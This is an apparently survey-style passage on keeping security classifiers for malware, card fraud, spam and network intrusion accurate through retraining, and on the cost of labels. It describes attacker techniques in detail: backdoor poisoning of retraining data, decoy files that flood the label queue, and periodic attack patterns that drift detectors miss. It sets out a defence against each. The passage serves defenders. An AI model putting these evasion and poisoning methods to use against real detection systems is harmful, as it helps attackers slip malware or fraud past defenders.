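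Adding more poisoned files could also backfire on the attacker. CADE's network compresses each file into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the file from them, so it has to keep different files apart. When many poisoned files fall in the benign region, the network runs out of room and moves files with the pattern elsewhere, where they look unfamiliar. In one Windows test, disguised malware lay an average of 1.15 units from the centre of the benign class with 100 poisoned files and 2.33 units with 1,000. In a larger network with more room, the distance hardly changed.

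These tests probably overstate what poisoning can achieve in practice, because all the files added for retraining were poisoned, with no ordinary new ones to dilute them. They also covered only one update, so they don't show whether analysts who catch a few of the disguised files could correct the classifier at the next update.

### Filling the queue for labels

Suppose experts label the 50 most uncertain files each week, and one week all 50 are new malware. If attackers submit 500 decoys with the same scores, experts will label, on average, only 50 × 50/550 = 4.5 of the malware files. If the decoys score slightly closer to 0.5, experts will label only decoys. FARM, the system for recognising new families, needed about ten examples of a family to begin recognising it. At 4.5 a week, collecting ten labelled examples would take more than two weeks.

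This is a calculation, but Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, measured a similar effect on photographs. They hid a backdoor pattern in 0.5% of the new images and adjusted those images until the classifier was very uncertain about them. A simulated expert then labelled 1% of all the images in each of ten rounds. Random choice picked 8.6% of the poisoned images over the ten rounds, while entropy-based uncertainty sampling picked 89.4%, all in the first round. About 45% of the images labelled in that round were poisoned. The backdoor then worked 44% of the time, compared with 16% under random choice, even though every label was correct.

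The attackers in this experiment had full access to the classifier. When Zhi and colleagues designed the images with a different model, uncertainty sampling selected them about as often as random sampling did. Keeping the model secret is therefore a useful defence that requires no labels.

Decoys can slow learning even without a backdoor. In simulations by Miller, Hu and colleagues, the attacker added one example per round that the classifier was very uncertain about, chosen to teach it as little as possible. On simple artificial data, the harm lasted for only about 15 labels, but on handwritten digits the attack delayed learning much more. Choosing examples to label at random held up well under attack, but learning was slow when there was no attack. Switching at random between uncertainty sampling and a rule that estimates how much each label would help worked well with or without an attack.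 *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) notes that such a mixture has other uses, such as finding unknown classes.

### Provoking alarms and avoiding them

Attackers can try to set off an alarm by sending unusual files. If every alarm triggers an update, they could use up the team's updates, much as random noise did in Dasari's experiments. Limiting extra updates or checking a sample of files before each one would contain this.

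Attackers can also try to avoid triggering drift detectors, many of which compare data from two periods. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, proved that such a detector misses any change that leaves the averages of the two periods equal in every comparison it makes. Suppose it compares the latest seven days with the seven before. If attackers send 70 malicious files every Monday and none on other days, each period contains 70, so the detector finds no difference. In tests on artificial data, a standard detector missed the patterns it was predicted to miss, with one exception. Changing the length of a comparison period exposed some of these patterns.

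This trick is of limited use to attackers. In the week when the Monday attacks begin, the count rises from 0 to 70, which the detector can detect. A team can also run two detectors, one with seven-day periods and one with ten-day periods. A daily count that repeats every seven days and every ten days must be the same every day, so in principle no uneven pattern escapes both. If both detectors monitor only the inputs, the second needs no labels.

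Attackers might instead proceed slowly, so that each change is too small to notice. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) tested gradual poisoning of anomaly detectors for industrial control systems and found the detectors fairly robust, even though they were periodically retrained on a mix of old and new data. *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection* (2026) studies a more direct method, in which attackers design evasive malware that barely changes common drift statistics.

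### Why faster updates help both sides

A new evasion technique that appears at a random time works for an average of 15 days before the next monthly update, but only 3.5 days before the next weekly one. More frequent updates also let poisoned files reach the classifier sooner, and a team that updates daily has less than a day to check them.

A holding period gives the team time to check new files before training on them. With a one-week hold and weekly updates, an evasion technique keeps working for 10.5 days on average (3.5 days waiting for the next update plus the 7-day hold), compared with 15 days under monthly updates with no hold.

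*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) recommends a similar delay for the copies of Wikipedia that developers use to train models. Attackers who can predict when Wikipedia will copy an article need to control the article for only a few minutes. Volunteers find vandalism on the English Wikipedia after 2.5 hours on average, so a longer delay would stop many of these attacks, though not those on articles that few people check. Copying articles in random order would also make the attack harder to time. Malware would need a much longer delay, because antivirus engines can take weeks to recognise it.

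A predictable schedule also helps attackers who only want to evade the classifier. If they release new malware just after a monthly update, it has 30 days to spread instead of an average of 15. Varying the date helps the defender only if attackers can't tell when an update has happened, and those who regularly test their files against the product probably can. It is unclear how often attackers time releases this way.

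In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, Wang and Feizi (2023) limit the influence of any one period by training a separate model each month and having the latest 24 vote. An attack that lasts six months then affects only six votes. On about 192,000 news headlines, they proved that attacks lasting up to six to nine months would leave a sizeable share of predictions unchanged. The method lost little accuracy and needs no extra labels.

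On malware, the vote would also delay detection of new families. If only models trained after a family appears can recognise it, the vote would miss that family for about a year, until those models formed a majority. With three models, the delay would be two months, but two months of poisoned data could then control the vote.

### What four common defences cost in labels

The table estimates the cost of four defences for a team that labels 50 files a week. The figures are calculations, not test results.

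| Attack | Defence | Cost in labels | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoys fill the queue | Limit the number of labels per source | None | Attackers can open more accounts |
| Attackers exploit the selection rule | Choose some files at random, regardless of the rule | 10 of the 50 each week | Seldom finds small families |
| Poison makes a new version miss known malware | Test each version on trusted files before release | 200 malicious files at the start, then occasional replacements | Does not reveal backdoors |
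| The team discovers poison after release | Return to an older version and recheck recent labels | Up to 400 for eight weeks of labels | The older version is out of date |

Suppose the 500 decoys come from five accounts and the team labels at most two files per account each week. The decoys then take at most ten labels, which leaves at least 40 for the real malware if it comes from many sources. With 250 accounts, the attackers could take all 50 labels again. The limit can also exclude useful files from a large, honest contributor.

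Decoys can't crowd out random labels so easily, but random labels won't get a small new malware family labeled when decoys fill the queue. If 10,000 files arrive in a week, the 500 decoys are 5% of them, so ten random labels a week would include a decoy about once every two weeks. The 50 files of new malware are only 0.5%, so the random labels would include one of them about once in 20 weeks.

A test before release would have caught the damage that Dolejš and colleagues measured. Of 200 malicious files like those in their test, the original detector would catch about 189 and the poisoned one about 172. Defenders can reuse the same files to test every later version and to check whether a classifier has forgotten old malware. The files won't reveal a backdoor unless some happen to contain its pattern.

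Switching back to an older version needs no labels, but it only helps if the team kept one from before the poisoning began. To update that version again, the team has to find the poisoned files among those it recently labeled. If it recorded where each file came from and the poison came from a few sources, it can recheck only the files from those sources instead of all 400.

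## Do the findings from malware hold for fraud, spam and network intrusion?

A few fresh labels also considerably improve classifiers in tests on fraud, spam and network intrusion. The fields differ in which labels a team can get, and how soon. Fraud investigators check only the most suspicious payments, mail users mostly report spam that has reached their inbox, and few people can tell an attack from ordinary traffic on a network they don't run. Methods for choosing labels and detecting drift therefore carry over from malware less well than the general case for retraining.

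| | Malware | Card fraud | Spam | Network intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies labels | Antivirus engines, experts | Investigators, cardholders | Mail users | The network's own analysts |
| When labels arrive | Days to weeks | Days for checked cards, weeks to months for the rest | Soon, if a user reacts at all | When an analyst has time |
| Malicious share | About 10% of Android apps | About 0.2% of payments | Large | Usually small |
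| What attackers change | Code and packaging | Shops, amounts and timing | Wording, links and senders | Tools and targets |
| Cost of a miss | An infected device | The stolen sum | Annoyance, or a phishing victim | An intruder in the network |
| Cost of a false alarm | Blocked software | An investigator's time | A lost message | An analyst's time |

It is harder to compare how fast attackers change, because studies measure how fast classifiers get worse, and changes in honest behaviour cause part of that decline. For example, cardholders spend more and differently during holidays.

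### Card fraud has two streams of labels

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a system modelled on their industrial partner's. Fixed rules first block obvious frauds. A classifier then scores the payments that went through and passes the riskiest to investigators, who phone the cardholders. When investigators find a compromised card, they block it and usually check its other recent payments, so one call can yield several labels. Most other payments stay unlabelled until a cardholder disputes them. The system counts a payment as genuine if nobody disputes it within a set period, such as a month.

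The investigators' labels are recent, but they cover only payments that already looked suspicious. Labels for all payments arrive later, when the fraud they describe may have changed. If a team trains one classifier on both, the late labels outweigh the few recent ones. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore trained a separate classifier on each set of labels and averaged the two scores.

They tested this on more than 75 million online payments from 2013 and 2014–15. Investigators could check 100 cards a day, and the remaining labels arrived after 15 days. All the classifiers retrained daily, except for a static model. The table shows what share of the 100 checked cards turned out to be compromised:

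| Labels used for training | 2013 | 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Static model | 20% | 23% |
| Late labels only | 24% | 24% |
| Both streams, one classifier | 25% | 25% |
| Every recent payment, labelled at once | 27% | 31% |
| Investigators' labels only | 35% | 36% |
| Both streams, separate classifiers | 38% | 38% |

In 2014–15, daily retraining on late labels was hardly better than no retraining. Most of the improvement came from the 100 cards that investigators checked each day. A classifier trained on the investigators' labels even beat one trained on correct labels for every recent payment, which no real team could have. That comparison is not quite fair, because the investigators' classifier trained on 30 days of payments and the fully labelled one on 15. Full labelling was also better at ranking all payments, although a team that can check only 100 cards a day cares mainly about the top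 of the list. In a similar test with a seven-day delay, the fully labelled classifier had a 96% chance of scoring a random fraud above a random genuine payment, compared with 87% for the one trained on the investigators' labels alone.

Uncertainty sampling is hard to use in fraud detection. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues argue that investigators would ignore requests to check payments chosen only to improve the classifier, because each such check leaves a riskier payment unchecked. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) still treats the investigators' checks as a form of selective labelling, in a system with the same two classifiers.

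Labels from the riskiest payments misrepresent ordinary payments. A standard correction gives less weight to the kinds of payment investigators are most likely to check. When Dal Pozzolo and colleagues applied it to the investigators' classifier, the share of compromised cards among those checked fell from 32% to about 26%, probably because the correction also gave less weight to the most likely frauds.

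Unlike malware teams, fraud teams can learn of their classifier's confident mistakes without random labelling, although only after a delay. If a new kind of fraud gets a very low score, no investigator will look at it, but some victims will notice the missing money and complain.

Disputed payments also show how much money each missed fraud loses. The 2014–15 data contained about 180,000 payments a day and roughly 10,800 frauds a month. Suppose each missed fraud costs €100 and recall falls by one percentage point a month. If an update costs €1,000, the square-root formula gives a retraining interval of 13 days. Daily retraining is best only if an update costs about €6, which is plausible if the process is fully automatic.

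The system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe retrains once a day, in the evening, when enough investigators' labels have come in. In the meantime, investigators can add or remove hand-written rules. Dasari calls periodic retraining a common default in production, but one payment firm's daily schedule is weak evidence of how often mail providers or security companies retrain.

### When the truth arrives months later

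A label delay of 15 days is optimistic for fraud detection. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) puts the usual delay at 30 to 180 days, which is too long for drift detectors that monitor errors, such as ADWIN, to be used in their original form. Even with prompt labels, ADWIN triggered its updates on false alarms in Dasari's fraud test.

Some tools estimate accuracy from the classifier's own confidence. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), these estimates tend to be too high when the relation between features and label changes, which is when a team most needs a warning. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues at American Express, 2025) describes a detector that needs no labels and detects drift better than earlier methods when computing power is limited. Like any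 such detector, it can't show by itself whether a change has caused more errors.

Late labels also delay testing. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* reports that evaluating a fraud model in a payment system commonly involves observing outcomes for 120 days or more. By then, a team that retrains daily would have replaced the tested version about 120 times. Large payment processors usually run a new version alongside the old one before they switch. Investigators could then compare the two quickly by checking only the payments on which they disagree.

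Outsiders can hardly study retraining intervals for card fraud, because the payment data are confidential. The popular public dataset of European card payments contains 284,807 transactions, 492 of them fraudulent, but it covers only two days in September 2013 (*Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance*, 2025).

### Spam filters can ask their users

Sculley (2007), in *Online Active Learning Methods for Fast Label-Efficient Spam Filtering*, tested filters that decide whether to request a label as soon as they have classified a message. One rule requests it with probability

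b / (b + |p|)

where |p| is the message's distance from the boundary between spam and wanted mail, and b sets how many labels the filter requests overall. With b = 0.1, the filter always asks about a message on the boundary, asks about half of those at a distance of 0.1, and asks about 9% of those at a distance of 1. A simpler rule asks about every message within a fixed distance and about no others.

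On two collections of 92,189 and 37,822 messages, these rules performed as well as choosing messages at random, while using as little as a tenth as many labels. In one run with about 3,000 labels, the simpler rule was selecting fewer than 1% of messages for labelling by the end. *Relaxed Online SVMs in the TREC Spam Filtering Track* (Sculley and Wachman, 2007) reports that a similar rule came close to the results of full labelling in a later competition.

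Like uncertainty sampling for malware, the simpler rule can miss mistakes that the classifier makes with confidence. Sculley warns of a filter that is "never in doubt, but never correct" and so never selects the messages whose labels would correct it. This didn't happen in the tests, because the filters changed gradually and tended to make uncertain mistakes before confident ones. New malware families may cause confident mistakes without causing uncertain ones first.

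Sculley suggests asking each user to label one or two messages a day. A provider with a million willing users would get more than a million labels a day. The problem would be the quality of the labels rather than their number, because people disagree about what counts as spam, and spammers can open accounts and mark their own messages as wanted. The tests used the collections' own labels, supplied immediately, so they don't show how well the rules cope with such errors.

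Without such requests, a provider learns mainly about the mail it delivers. Users complain about spam in their inbox, but many never check the spam folder for wrongly blocked messages. A provider that retrains on complaints alone will learn to block more and more mail, so it also needs some labels from the spam folder. The reverse is true of fraud, where investigators find false alarms quickly but missed fraud surfaces late.

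Complaints are also a poor source of labels for phishing, because victims don't report messages they believe. Phishing isn't a separate class in Sculley's collections, so good results on them are weak evidence of how often a phishing detector needs retraining.

### Network traffic is plentiful, but labels are not

Labelling network traffic takes local knowledge. A large transfer at night could be a backup or a theft, and only someone who knows the network can tell. Horchulhack, Viegas and Santin (2026), in *A Reliable Stream Learning Model for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, criticise earlier studies for assuming that labels are always available. Zha, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Latent Manifold*, note that organisations often can't store old traffic, and can't share it because it may contain private data. Retraining on old and new examples together, which helps reduce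 forgetting, may then be impossible.

In *INSOMNIA*, Andresini, Pendlebury and colleagues (2021) made an early attempt to reduce the number of labels needed. They extended the TESSERACT rules for realistic tests to network traffic and built a detector that combines selective labelling with labels it estimates itself.

Network intrusion classifiers can decay quickly. In *Generative Active Adaptation for Drifting and Imbalanced Network Intrusion Detection*, Gupta, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on July traffic from a Spanish internet provider. Its F1 score fell from 0.96 to 0.69 on August traffic. On simulated attacks, a classifier's score fell from 0.99 to 0.61 between one year's data and the next, but time was not the only cause, because the second year's network had more than 400 target machines instead of ten.

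Their system, NetGuard, requests labels for traffic that is unlike the old traffic and lies in sparsely populated regions. It then generates artificial examples of rare attacks. These are F1 scores on the later data:

| Labels for updating | Simulated attacks, neural network | Provider's traffic, neural network | Provider's traffic, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.606 | 0.688 | 0.743 |
| 0.5%, by uncertainty | 0.677 | 0.690 | 0.857 |
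| 0.5%, by CLUE | 0.752 | 0.138 | 0.923 |
| 1%, NetGuard | 0.860 | 0.897 | 0.993 |
| Full labelling | 0.932 | 0.934 | 0.996 |

NetGuard had twice as many labels as the other two methods in this table, but that doesn't explain its lead on the provider's traffic. When 1% of that traffic was labelled, the neural network still scored only 0.684 with uncertainty sampling and 0.369 with CLUE. Updating with CLUE gave much worse results than not updating, as some selection rules did on malware.

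Uncertainty sampling distributed labels poorly across the simulated attacks. Of about 800 labels, 578 went to one type of attack, and none went to three other types that made up 28% of the data. Random sampling would have labeled more than 200 examples of those three types, but Gupta and colleagues did not test it.

About three quarters of the records in this test were attacks. If only one record in 1,000 were an attack, labelling 1,000 randomly chosen records would find about one attack. The small labelling budgets that worked here could therefore fail on ordinary traffic.

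*Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* (2026) keeps the retraining schedule fixed and varies the number of labels:

labels this period = maximum × unfamiliar records now / highest number of unfamiliar records so far

If the maximum is 1,000 labels and the drift detector finds 200 unfamiliar records when its highest count is 500, the team labels 400 records. This method labelled 0.083% of the traffic instead of 0.1%, with an F1 score of 0.893 instead of 0.897. However, the task was to recognise types of device, not attacks.

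### Forty updates to an alert filter

Many security teams receive more alerts from their intrusion detection systems than they can read. In *STRAL*, Ndichu, Ozawa and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers that pick out the important alerts. One stream had about 845,000 alerts, 1.9% of them important. Each updating policy in the table used 2,000 labels, or 0.24% of the stream. The alarm, ADWIN, needed no labels because it monitored the classifier's scores. The F1 scores are derived from the paper's other figures.

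| Updates | Alerts chosen for labelling | Recall | False alarms per million unimportant alerts | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.1% | 1,688 | 0.50 |
| Schedule | Random | 44.7% | 3,660 | 0.55 |
| Alarm | Random | 70.2% | 10,081 | 0.63 |
| Alarm | Most uncertain | 40.5% | 3,894 | 0.50 |
| Alarm | Highest scores | 50.3% | 4,747 | 0.58 |
| Alarm | Half uncertain, half highest | 40.3% | 4,241 | 0.50 |

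When both policies used random labels, the alarm led to much higher recall than the schedule but almost three times as many false positives. Which is better depends on how many alerts the analysts can read. The schedule used up its 40 updates less than halfway through the stream, so the comparison did not test evenly spaced updates.

Labeling randomly chosen examples worked better than labeling those the classifier was uncertain about, as it did on Windows malware with very small labeling budgets. However, chance may explain some of these differences. When Ndichu and colleagues repeated the last policy on five samples of the same data, the gain in recall ranged from 4 to 16 percentage points.

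The updates also made the classifier forget. Under the last policy, it gained 3,000 detections but lost 2,328 of the static model's 5,805. Each update used only about 50 new labels and none of the original examples. A random forest retrained on the original examples and all the new labels lost only 47 detections and gained 7,294, but its false alarms rose from 8 to 19,638.

A check before release stopped the forgetting, but it did so by rejecting all 71 new versions, so the team would have paid for 3,550 labels and kept the old classifier. The check accepted a new version only if neither recall nor the false positive rate got worse on a set of mostly older labelled alerts. A test on old examples should therefore allow small losses if the new version is much better on recent ones.

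On another stream, the static model already caught 99.2% of the attacks. Forty scheduled updates with 2,000 labels did not change a single verdict.

### Which findings carry over

| Finding from malware | Card fraud | Spam | Network intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few fresh labels bring much of the benefit | Yes | Yes | Yes, but mostly where attacks were common |
| Late labels make retraining much less useful | Yes | Untested | Untested |
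| Uncertainty sampling beats random choice if the budget is large enough | Hard to apply | Yes | Untested with large budgets |
| Alarms can replace many scheduled updates with little loss | Untested, and error alarms come too late | Untested | Unclear |

Self-training looks unpromising for fraud and intrusion. It worked on jailbreaks because the first detector was almost always right. In the fraud test, even the best system was wrong about 62 of the 100 cards it ranked highest each day, so retraining on its alerts as if they were all frauds would add more wrong labels than right ones. For intrusion, the static alert filter missed 64% of important alerts, so self-training on its output would have labelled them unimportant.

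The intrusion studies also reveal little about attackers who respond to retraining, because Gupta and colleagues and Zha and colleagues both exclude adversarial drift. Gupta and colleagues explain that realistic attack traffic of this kind requires specialised test networks. Their results apply to changes in ordinary traffic and to new types of attack, but an intruder who tests each new version of the classifier could make it outdated much faster.
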